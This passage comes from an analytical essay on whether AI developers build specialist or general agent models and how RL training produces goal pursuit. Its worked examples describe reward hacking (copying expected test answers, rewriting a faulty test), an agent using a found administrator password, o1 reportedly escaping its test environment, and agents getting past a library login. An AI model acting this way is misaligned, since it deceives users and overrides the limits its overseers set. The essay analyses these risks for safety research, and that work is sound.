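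The student is meant to follow the mathematics teacher on mathematics and the coding teacher on code. DeepSeek reports that this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with combining models' weights directly.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places three other recent models, MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, in the same family. Their developers must each decide which teacher is relevant to a task, how much weight to give it, and what to do when teachers' habits conflict. For example, a chat specialist might have learned to stop and ask a question where a coding specialist had learned to keep working.

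Drexler argued in section 17.5 that the best way to build broad ability is to combine focused competencies. In a sense these developers agree, but they do the combining during training and give customers a single network. They can test each specialist before the merger, but the finished product has no separate mathematics or search part that a customer could remove. The specialists were also never very narrow, since each began as a copy of a broad base model.

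Broad networks have also become cheaper to run for their size. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, another mixture of experts, uses only about 3% of its parameters (49 billion of 1.6 trillion) on each token. Barnett expected the cost of running generalists to push developers toward specialization, but this design gives them less reason to specialize.

### ChatGPT agent

The same consolidation took place in products, as when OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

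The town engineer working with river readings might want one agent that can handle both web forms and long analyses. With two products, the engineer has to guess in advance which task will be the hard part, and then carry half-finished work from one product to the other. A single agent keeps everything it has learned so far in its context.

A merged product can still call several models, so the merger is better evidence of what OpenAI thought customers wanted than of whether it used a single model. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's technical reports are stronger evidence that developers put the different skills into the same network.

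### Specialists that developers still build

There is a serious economic case against relying on one broad model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that most of the calls an agent makes to a language model are narrow and repetitive. An agent that processes invoices, for example, may need to extract the same five fields thousands of times a day, a task that doesn't require broad abilities. The paper argues that small models are already capable enough for such calls and much cheaper to run. For jobs that need general conversation, it favors systems that combine different kinds of models. It is a position paper, but its reasoning is close to Drexler's and applies best to work that is frequent, stable and easy to check.

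Small specialists can also be quick to train. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) describes InfoSeeker-3B, a research agent built on a general model with three billion parameters. Its first round of supervised training, on examples from a larger teacher model, took two hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The developers then used reinforcement learning, followed by a second round of training on 3,450 good attempts, which they filtered from 16,494 using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

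However, InfoSeeker fits Barnett's account fairly well. Its training was cheap because others had already paid for the general model it started from, the larger model that taught it, and the commercial model that judged its attempts. Training a specialist this way depends on others building expensive general models.

Developers have continued to release specialized models in 2026, including TranslateGemma and QUEST-35B. QUEST-35B carries out long research tasks and writes reports with citations. *QUEST* (2026) reports that it did best overall among recent open-weight research agents and approached or surpassed closed ones across eight benchmarks, though these are its developers' own results. The model is specialized in the kind of job it does, but it still has to research whatever subject a user brings to it.

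DeepSeek also released a variant called Speciale, whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning tasks and allowed longer outputs. On the February 2025 Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, Speciale scored 99.2 and wrote about 27,000 tokens per problem, while the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 92.5 and wrote about 19,000. Because DeepSeek changed both the training tasks and the length limit, it is unclear how much of the gain came from specializing. In this case the specialist cost more to run, and DeepSeek kept tighter length limits on the standard model to reduce cost and delay.

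Specialized models therefore still beat general ones in some cases, on price or on peak performance. But the expectation that developers would build them from scratch has largely gone. Nearly all the specialized models described here were derived from general models or trained on their outputs.

### Different models or copies of one

Drexler thinks events support his view. In his January 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he wrote that multi-component AI systems "have become dominant". He described the state of the art as a pool of resources, with diverse models combined into systems and copied into thousands of roles. In his account, agents mostly organize work on bounded tasks and do not pursue goals of their own.

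His footnote supports this by citing a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that compound systems were "increasingly" producing the best results. That is a weaker claim than "dominant", and it predates all the agent models discussed above, so it cannot show what developers did after they began training general agents in earnest.

He is surely right, though, if "component" is defined loosely. Zhang and colleagues describe current agents working in persistent workspaces with files, terminals, browsers, logs, permissions and procedures for checking results. They also describe "skills", reusable procedures that tell an agent how to plan a certain kind of task, use its tools and recover from errors. An agent with all of this is a system of many parts, but perhaps only one of them is a trained model, and a skill adds instructions to a general model without making it narrower.

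The number of components is also a poor guide to how many different models a system uses. Perplexity Computer uses models from several companies. Another system might use several fine-tuned versions of one base model, and a third might run a single set of weights under different instructions. All three count as compound systems, but Drexler relied in 2019 on components lacking certain abilities, and only separately trained narrow models would lack them.

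DeepSeek's method for producing search tasks is a good example. One agent explores a topic and composes a question, several others try to answer it, and another checks the answers. DeepSeek keeps a question only when the checker confirms that the reference answer is right and every attempted answer is wrong. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the whole pipeline as based on DeepSeek-V3.2 itself, although its structure looks very much like a set of Drexler's services. The answering agents differ in their instructions and in which saved version of a model they run. DeepSeek also used the model to play the customer in the customer-service test.

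*DeepSeek-V4* goes further. For tasks with no simple test of success, the network that DeepSeek is training also grades the attempts, and its grading improves during training. Human raters supply only a small set of examples.

In the same work, DeepSeek replaced a small specialist model with its main model. Before a chatbot replies, some model has to decide whether to search the web, write the search queries and identify the subject. Developers conventionally give these tasks to a separate small model, which has to read the whole conversation even though the main model will process the same text. DeepSeek instead added special markers that make the main model do each task, reusing the computation it has already done. Users wait less for a reply, and engineers have one fewer model to maintain. Drexler expected developers to economize by stripping out whatever a component didn't need for its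 task, but DeepSeek economized by removing the whole component.

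## What it means to train a model to pursue goals

DeepSeek's training tasks included web searches, software repairs and holiday plans, but reinforcement learning worked in much the same way for all of them. Following one task through the procedure shows how it could produce a system that pursues goals even though nobody wrote a goal into the model.

### One task, eight attempts

Suppose a developer wants to make a model better at repairing software. One training task is to fix a small program that counts the days between two dates but gives wrong answers around leap years.

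1. The model receives the task in ordinary language: repair the program so that all its tests pass.
2. The developer supplies an environment, here a sealed-off computer on which the model can read files, edit them and run commands.
3. Eight instances of the model attempt the task separately. Each one acts, receives the result and then chooses its next action, perhaps fifty times over. The model picks its words partly at random, so the eight attempts differ.
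4. When an attempt ends, a program runs 20 tests, each with a different pair of dates. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
5. The training procedure changes the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

The developer repeats this with other tasks, many thousands of times in all. The purpose is to raise the expected reward:

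*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*τ*)]

*θ* stands for the model's weights, *τ* for one whole attempt from first action to last, and *R*(*τ*) for the score of that attempt. E means the average over all the attempts that a model with those weights might make. A model that repairs the date program a quarter of the time has an expected reward of 0.25 on that task. Opening the right file or making a sensible edit earns no separate credit, because only the whole attempt has a score.

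To decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt, many developers compare it with the others in its group. They calculate its group-normalized advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

*R*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, *m* is the group's mean score, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each pass therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

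In the basic method, this number applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt. A pointless detour in a passing attempt gets the same +1.73 as the edit that fixed the program. Over thousands of tasks, detours also appear in many failed attempts, so most of the undeserved credit should cancel out.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Otherwise, the rarer a pass is, the more strongly training reinforces it. A single pass among eight gets +2.65, even if it used a method the developer would have hated.

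### What the score leaves out

Suppose that in one of the two passing attempts, the model corrected the leap-year rule. In the other, it opened the test file, copied the 20 expected answers, and rewrote the program to return them. The second program is useless for any other pair of dates, but it scored 1, so that attempt also gets +1.73, and training makes both approaches more likely. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

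The score shows that 20 tests passed, but not how the model got them to pass, whether it opened files it wasn't supposed to open, or whether the program works on other pairs of dates. It also doesn't distinguish between failures. An attempt that found the correct rule but mistyped a variable gets −0.58, as does one that stopped early and truthfully reported that it couldn't find the fault, and one that deleted half the program.

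Under pass-or-fail scoring, admitting failure never scores better than trying again, and trying again sometimes works, so training can produce persistence. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, claims that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Pass-or-fail scoring is a plausible mechanism for the tendency it describes.

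Developers can also score how a model reaches its result. If the checker gives 0 to any attempt that opens the test file, only one of the eight passes. The honest repair then gets +2.65 and the copied answers get −0.38. But someone has to anticipate the shortcut or catch it. Where nobody can write the rule down, developers may train a second model to estimate what people would approve of, which gives the first model something new to exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper on reward hacking, warns that optimizing such an estimate can be dangerous, because the estimate might overlook side effects or encourage a system to seek power.

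Scoring ends with the attempt, so later events can't change the score. Training of this kind therefore gives no direct reward for long-range influence, which is reassuring and fits Drexler's picture of bounded tasks.

### Recognizing goal pursuit by conduct

Researchers can watch what a model does much more easily than they can read its aims from its weights. Four kinds of conduct are good evidence that a system is pursuing a goal:

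- It works toward the same end over many steps.
- It changes its methods when one is blocked.
- It treats obstacles as things to remove or get around.
- It stops when it has reached the end.

Stopping belongs on the list because it helps identify the system's goal. A system that keeps going after finishing its supposed job was probably pursuing a different goal or just repeating itself.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a rival definition based on a system's internal workings. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within it. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because the person who designed it did the searching. On the podcast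 AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define and described his group's definition as "very mechanistic".

Defining a goal by a network's internal workings can explain why a system would keep pursuing it in a new situation, but researchers mostly lack the knowledge of those workings needed to apply the definition. A definition based on behavior can become trivial because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, any object's behavior fits some objective, even if only the objective of behaving exactly as it does. Researchers can avoid this problem by blocking the system's usual route to an outcome. If the system reaches the same outcome another way, the goal explains something that a list of past actions would not.

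A thermostat keeps working toward a fixed result but can't change its method. It can hold a room at 20 degrees for years, but if someone leaves a window open, it can only run the boiler for longer, not look for the window and close it.

A chess engine shows all four kinds of behavior, but only on the board. It keeps playing for a win, finds a new plan when the opponent blocks the old one, captures pieces that are in its way, and stops at checkmate. It does nothing to prevent its owner from unplugging it, because the power cord is not part of the game. The LessWrong essay *AGI isn't just a technology* places agency on a spectrum and describes a chess program as having a limited amount. How much a system's goal pursuit matters depends on the obstacles it can recognize and act on, and a model with access to a command line can act on many.

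A base language model, which has had only pre-training, can write about a character pursuing a goal without pursuing that goal itself. Given the opening of a story about a jewel thief, it might write that the thief tries the door, then the skylight, and then bribes a guard. The model is only continuing the story, so if the next sentence says that the thief gives up crime to open a bakery, it will write about the bakery instead of the theft.

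A model that is only playing a character can still have real effects. If the character is a hacker and software runs each command it types, the attack can do the same harm whether the goal belongs to the model or only to the character. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen considered the danger of planning inside a question-answering system mostly theoretical. He later added that he changed his mind after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

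Now suppose a coding agent has to repair the date program for a real customer, and one of the tests wrongly requires February 1900 to have 29 days. Century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, so a correct program fails this test. The agent could report the mistake and leave the test alone. It could also delete the test or add a line to the program that makes 1900 a leap year.

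Adding the line shows persistence and resourcefulness in pursuit of the wrong goal. The customer typed "make all the tests pass" but wanted correct dates. In training with the same faulty test, the extra line would have scored 1 and the honest report 0. If the customer then blocked changes to the tests and the agent found another way to alter them, that would be strong evidence that its goal was to make every test pass and that it was treating the block as an obstacle.

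### Reward and goal

In section 18 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler distinguishes the machinery of reinforcement learning, which runs attempts, records scores and changes weights, from the agent it produces, which has a different job. He argues that the common description of reinforcement learning as creating a system that wants reward confuses the two. He also notes that modern systems pool the experience of many instances, so an instance does not learn from "its own" experience. In the date example, the instance that found the leap-year rule had finished before the update, and the next version of the model learned from all eight attempts.

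In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that the usual training methods don't generally produce what he calls reward optimizers, agents that reliably choose reward over finishing the task when they can't have both. He reasoned that reward strengthens whatever the system was computing when it acted well, and that most of that computation concerns the task.

In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash, picking it up and carrying it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its habits, but its training so far hasn't taught it to act in order to get the button pressed.

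Turner argues that selecting for high reward during training doesn't necessarily produce systems that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward during training.

In a maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. Going to doors and going to red things therefore earn identical scores, so the developer can't tell from the score which aim the agent has learned. If the agent is then moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to the doors, or it might go just as skillfully to the red objects. Similarly, programs that pass their tests are usually correct, but the faulty-test example is an exception.

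In a later essay, Turner argued that reward hacking by recent language models does not refute his view, because nearly all of it consists of finding unintended solutions to tasks, such as copying expected answers, rather than seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that tampering was rare in that model, but the experiment tested only for tampering. As Turner says, researchers have no reliable way to test why a model chose an action, since different motives can produce the same behavior.

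He also withdrew part of his original case, the 2022 assumption that a system would learn about its task long before it learned about reward. Language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this training can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

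Gwern disagrees more fundamentally. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, he argued to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "goal", which *Two notions of a goal* calls success metrics and target states. In the date example, the success metric is the score an attempt gets in training, and the target state is whatever the agent steers toward while it works. After training, the agent still acts, but no score changes its weights.

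The customer with the date program can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because an agent that aims at passing tests will copy the answers whether or not it cares about the score. The dispute matters more for predicting what an agent would do if it could access the scoring program or believed that nobody was grading it.

### The prompt and the weights

A model's goal can come from its prompt or from its weights. A goal in the prompt, such as "Repair the date program", disappears when the instance shuts down, and another instance of the same model may be working on an unrelated task. A goal in the weights is present in every instance, whatever its instructions. One way to tell them apart is to change the instructions. If a model keeps altering tests across many jobs after users tell it not to, the tendency probably comes from its training.

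A model trained on many tasks tends to get its goal from the prompt and its persistence from its weights. Because the assigned goal differs each time, training can reward working hard toward whatever the prompt asks for, and trying again when something fails, but not a fixed attachment to one particular goal. The weights also retain other habits that often helped during training, such as looking for whatever checks the model's work.

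The LessWrong post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" in roughly this behavioral sense. It grants that language models seem to have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software tries to supply them. In the discussion, one participant says they can plan to destroy the world without wanting to. Another replies that the original question was whether a system could do such things without wanting anything at all. A persistent model with no fixed goal of its own is consistent with both remarks, because it need not want any particular outcome but behaves, while it works, as if it wants the one it was given.

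In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry contrasts the fixed drives of evolved creatures with the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. He says these systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and will sit forever if no one asks them a question. That fairly describes an idle chatbot, but "programmed" suggests more control than developers have. No engineer programmed the agent to copy the test answers; it found that method itself and scored well with it.

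### Which goals lead to subgoals

Much of the classic worry about AI agents concerns instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Nick Bostrom argued that a very wide range of final goals would lead an agent to pursue such subgoals, including self-preservation, keeping its goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent might therefore resist shutdown even if it didn't value survival for its own sake.

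In section 19 of his report, Drexler accepts Bostrom's argument but says it applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. He supports this with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. Acquiring a continent's worth of computers would not help it finish that sentence, and would waste resources. Drexler thinks essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded like this.

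Drexler expects the subgoals to persist as companies continue to improve AI, acquire hardware and protect useful software from damage. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow toward light, and says that an economy can show them without containing any agent that plans for them. He argues that equating them with a will would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem.

This works well against subgoals that help only in the long run, but less well against those that help soon. Suppose the coding agent has a 50% chance of finishing on its own and an 80% chance if it uses an administrator's password it has come across. If *R* is the value of success and *c* is the penalty for using the password, using it has the higher expected value whenever 0.3*R* > *c*, regardless of the task's length. With a pass-or-fail score, *R* is 1, and if the checker doesn't penalize password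 use, *c* is zero.

A bounded task limits how large a worthwhile subgoal can be. Taking over a data center to fix a date program would make no sense if the effort counted against the agent at all. But access, computing power or freedom from interruption can still help the agent while it works. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, which is a tightly bounded task. The story appears on the site as a warning, and one incident is little evidence of how often this happens.

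Drexler's remedy is to count the drawbacks, which in this example means making *c* large enough to outweigh the extra 30 points of success, but someone has to notice the password first. The distinction between short-lived and lasting subgoals is also less reassuring for longer jobs, because an agent with a three-week project has good reason to think about tomorrow's server maintenance, unlike one that needs its server for ten minutes.

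His exception for open-ended goals remains important. In section 18.9 he imagines a system driven by reinforcement learning, with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid. The objective has no upper limit, and training is no longer separate from use.

### Drexler's essay on wanting

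Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, extends his argument from tasks to motives, starting from what evolution and AI development each select. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that die before reproducing pass nothing on, so all of an animal's abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI development selects weights, network designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks. A system's own survival is not part of the objective, so the developer could delete the version that attempted the date program that same afternoon without changing any scores.

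He argues that this produces "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, leaving them somewhat less fit for the wild. He therefore worries mainly that AI systems could become too good at pleasing people, as social media feeds have, and so erode human judgment.

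In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss the opposing argument of the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who holds that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire instincts for self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. Drexler seems to have the better argument about systems that developers train and select in a laboratory. Whether an AI system gets copied does not depend on its ability to defend itself, and being good at surviving would not keep a model around for long if it did badly at its tasks.

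According to the essay, goal pursuit can also arise in other ways. Language models learn from text by and about people who value their lives and seek power, and Drexler says the models can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. In a note, he lists reinforcement learning in interactive environments as another route. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on particular choices in design and training. He thinks developers can manage it by changing those choices.

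The condition that Drexler puts in a note is now a standard stage in building agent models, so behavior contingent on it need not be unusual. Practice in getting past obstacles is enough for a coding agent to rewrite a test, even if it has no survival instinct.

The same note offers the reassurance that goals in reinforcement learning are specified externally, as reward functions. This is hard to reconcile with Drexler's 2019 argument. If reward and goal are different things, a developer can specify the reward without specifying the goal, as in the red doors example, where the reward function was clear.

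The essay also drops one of Drexler's earlier safeguards. In 2019 he expected much of the safety to come from systems having limited abilities. He now recommends systems that carry out tasks within scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability", and adds that in every role, the smarter the system, the better. Safety therefore depends more on permissions, and on how a capable model behaves when it reaches their limits.

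### Why varied tasks may favor planning

Hubinger and colleagues expected that training would sometimes produce a planner even when nobody asked for one. They call a trained model that searches for good plans a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because it sits below the optimizer that produced it, the training procedure.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* considers what a network must learn to succeed in many different situations. A network that always faces the same maze can memorize the turns, but one that faces a new maze every time does better to learn a way of finding routes. Chess and Go also have too many possibilities for any table of moves to cover. The best programs at the time used an explicit search that engineers had written. Hubinger and colleagues proposed that a network that became strong at chess through training alone would plausibly have had to learn something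 like that search itself.

Training a model to pursue goals applies more naturally to a broad agent than to a narrow service. A program that extracts the same five fields from every invoice can rely on fixed rules, while a model that both repairs software and plans trips has more use for a general way of making and revising plans. Training a model on varied tasks may therefore also push it toward planning.

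DeepSeek found that training on varied synthetic tasks improved scores with unfamiliar tools, which partly fits the prediction. But a large collection of flexible habits might have produced those scores without any internal search.

Language models also complicate the original definition. They now do much of their planning in writing, listing possible approaches, trying one, and going back after an error. When a model works from a prompt, its objective is also written in plain English. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with objectives that training had put inside a network, where nobody could read them. Written plans are easier to inspect, though they may not reveal everything that influenced the model's choice.

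They were cautious about their own theory, writing that the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood and that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. A model could cause the problems they worried about through persistence alone.

### Why tools become agents

Even if developers could avoid training agents, customers might demand them. Gwern's essay argues against Holden Karnofsky's proposal to keep advanced AI in the form of tools. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and displays the answer, while an agent also takes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

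Gwern's economic objection to AI that only gives advice is that people mainly want results. For example, they would rather be at their destination than know how to get there. Waiting for human approval also slows decisions. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, faster software can at most double the speed of the whole process. He adds that people may stop being useful checkers. In chess tournaments where humans and computers played as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 the teams were increasingly losing through human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

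His other objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses its own experiments can collect data on what it has learned least about, whereas one trained on a fixed dataset gets more examples of what it has already learned. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that human players had never reached.

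The market has largely confirmed the economic objection. For example, ChatGPT began as a chatbot, and OpenAI later added an agent that operates a computer. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Much of what today's models know came from pre-training, which involves no action in the world, and Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

His objections also apply more strongly to Karnofsky than to Drexler. Drexler's services include agents such as self-driving cars. A customer who doesn't want to drive is satisfied by a car that drives itself and has no use for one that chooses its own destinations. Competition therefore favors systems that act without waiting for approval, but it doesn't obviously favor systems with open-ended goals, unless the customer's own goal is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible.

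Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can match or beat tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, which makes it as good as the tool, and it does better where action helps. He adds the condition that the agent has had enough data to learn when to stop acting. Pass-or-fail training is a poor source of such data. In the date task, for example, the attempt that stopped and truthfully reported failure got −0.58.

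## The argument that breadth and goal pursuit together remove the safety

An agent that has learned to keep trying can do only as much harm as its abilities and permissions allow. If a coding agent knows nothing about networks, it may rewrite a faulty test, but it won't break into the computer that runs the test. Developers now give the same training in persistence to models that know a great deal about networks, and about most other things. The argument that this removes the safety of specialization has five premises and a conclusion:

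1. Specialist systems were safe largely because they lacked the means to do harm outside their tasks.
2. A general-purpose agent model has those means.
3. Training a model to pursue goals inclines it to use whatever means work.
4. The inclination carries over from one kind of work to another.
5. Limits that people set from outside, such as permissions and monitoring, do not fully replace the limits that a specialist had inside.
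6. Therefore, a model that joins breadth with trained goal pursuit loses much of the safety that specialization gave.

The argument is that a general model loses some of a specialist's safety margin, not that every general model will do harm. The size of the loss depends on how much "largely" and "not fully" amount to. If half of a specialist's safety came from its bounded objective, a general model with an equally bounded objective would keep that half. To conclude that all the safety is gone, someone would have to show that missing abilities were its only source.

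### One blocked task, four systems

Suppose a publisher wants an English edition of a chess game and the winner's commentary on it, both printed in a Russian magazine in 1927. The publisher's scan of the magazine ends after move 23. The remaining pages are on a library's server, behind a login page, and the publisher has no account. The publisher tries four systems, one for each combination of breadth and goal pursuit.

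| System | Breadth | Goal pursuit | What it could do about the missing pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system | Low | Low | Translate the commentary up to move 23 and stop |
| Chess engine | Low | High, but only on the board | Find strong moves from the position after move 23 |
| Base language model | High | Low | Write a plausible ending, with invented moves and commentary |
| General-purpose agent model | High | High | Look for another copy, write to the library, or try to get past the login page |

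The translation system, trained only to translate, returns half an article. The chess engine will search for a win from the last known position for as long as its clock allows, but it cannot find out what the players did in 1927. Neither system could get past the login page, even if asked.

The base language model was trained on text about libraries, passwords and the style of old chess magazines. It can produce an ending that looks entirely authentic, which might embarrass the publisher. If the prompt begins a story about a thief who guesses a librarian's password, the model will write a guess, but no software sends it to the library.

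The agent model has a browser and a command line. It could search other libraries' catalogues, find a later reprint of the game, or draft a polite email asking for access. It could also guess at passwords, look for a flaw in the login page, or search leaked data for a staff member's account. It is equally capable of the proper and improper routes. Of the four systems, only this one can choose between them, though the example doesn't show which route a real agent would take.

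### Why the two factors may multiply

Breaking into the server takes two steps. The agent has to find a route outside the scope of its task, and then it has to take that route. The chance of both is

P(oversteps) = P(finds a route) × P(takes it, once found)

Breadth and goal training together might matter more than either alone, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a narrow system without goal training finds an out-of-scope route in 1% of blocked jobs and takes 1% of the routes it finds. Suppose also that breadth raises the chance of finding a route to 50%, and goal training raises the chance of taking it to 20%.

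| | Without goal training: takes 0.01 of routes found | With goal training: takes 0.2 of routes found |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: finds a route in 0.01 of jobs | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Broad: finds a route in 0.5 of jobs | 0.005 | 0.1 |

In 10,000 blocked jobs, the narrow system without goal training oversteps once. Goal training alone raises this to 20 and breadth alone to 50, but together they raise it to 1,000. If the two effects added up, the total would be 69. A developer who tested each change separately would see two small increases and could easily miss how large the combined increase is.

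The formula always holds, but the table assumes that breadth changes only the chance of finding a route and that goal training changes only the chance of taking it. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. A persistent agent searches for longer, so goal training probably also helps it find routes. If that raised the chance of finding one from 0.5 to 0.8, the joint chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.16. Breadth may also make a model less likely to take a route, because a broad model may recognize that a login page means "keep out". If that cut the chance of taking a route from 0.2 to 0.02, the joint chance would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

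An average can also hide differences between routes. Suppose the model never takes a route that is plainly a break-in, but takes 40% of those that look innocent, such as a web address the library forgot to protect. If it finds equal numbers of each, it takes 20% of all the routes it finds, as in the table. But if the routes added by extra breadth are mostly break-ins, so that only one route in ten looks innocent, it takes 4% and the joint chance is 0.02.

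Longer jobs give a model more chances to overstep. If a job has ten blocked steps, each with an independent 10% chance of overstepping, the chance of at least one overstep is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the chance per step is 0.01%, the total is about 0.1%. But the steps are probably not independent, because a model that stays within one restriction will probably stay within the next. Oversteps would then cluster in fewer jobs, and the 65% would be too high.

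The severity of the harm may also grow with breadth. The narrow trading program could do damage only by buying and selling shares, while the money-maximizing system in section 18.9 of Drexler's report could also manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

His example complicates the first premise, though, because he gives the system access to other AI services as well as to the internet. The system therefore wouldn't need every ability in its own weights, since it could get the missing ones from specialized services. A narrow system's inability to do other tasks protects people only if it can't freely call on systems that can do them.

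### Which properties make the dangerous combination

Writers who attribute the danger to a combination of properties don't all name the same ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argues that this combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale.

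"Engineering the future", a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples of AI systems with only one of three properties: autonomy, generality or high capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but not general or especially capable. A small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre regards these as the least problematic kinds of AI. He expects systems with two of the properties to have wider uses and higher risks, and he opposes building any system that has all three in full. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" but warns that tools are not necessarily safe, comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

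Autonomy, in Aguirre's sense of independent action, differs slightly from goal pursuit. A simple auction bot can bid all night without supervision but fail as soon as the website changes its layout, while an agent that people watch closely can be very persistent. Aguirre's claim also depends on a third property, ability. He accepts general systems at human but not superhuman level as tools, so he objects to breadth and goal pursuit together only when ability is high enough. His claim is therefore narrower than the numbered argument, which could apply to a fairly mediocre agent with a stolen password.

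Keep the Future Human also recommends composite systems, built from AI and ordinary software, in which no component comes close to general intelligence. The whole system could be general and highly capable, while people monitor how the parts work together. This is close to Drexler's model, although Aguirre reaches it by asking what governments should permit. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one property.

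*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no way to act on the world. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but it has one if its developers count one category twice as heavily.

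Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, chiefly an irreversible loss of human control, and that eliminating any one would mitigate most categories of that risk. Breadth, as the numbered argument uses the word, falls partly under intelligence and partly under affordances, because an agent must both know about a route to its goal and be able to take it. For example, a general model that can only look up the weather has the intelligence but not the affordances.

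They propose a design called Scientist AI, which keeps the intelligence and removes the goals. Its world model produces theories that might explain the available data, favoring those that are simple and fit well. Its inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a given question is correct. If the publisher asked about the missing chess pages, the system might estimate a 70% chance that another library has them, but it wouldn't go and look.

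Each question has one correct probability according to the world model, and training pushes the system toward it. An ideally trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Real training only approximates that ideal, so Bengio and colleagues also limit what the system can do to computing probabilities.

Their proposal accepts breadth as long as the system does not pursue goals. They are also willing to consider narrow agents that do pursue goals, such as a driving system. These might operate safely if their limits make the risk of losing control small enough, though several narrow agents might still collude.

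However, leaving goal pursuit out of a model's training doesn't guarantee that the finished product lacks it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent without changing its weights, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out each answer, and feeding the results into the next question. They say an untuned language model can serve goals in a similar way. The base language model in the publisher's example was harmless partly because nobody had connected it to anything.

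In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) want regulators to distinguish between kinds of agent. They rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity is the difficulty of the goals a system can handle, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

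| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
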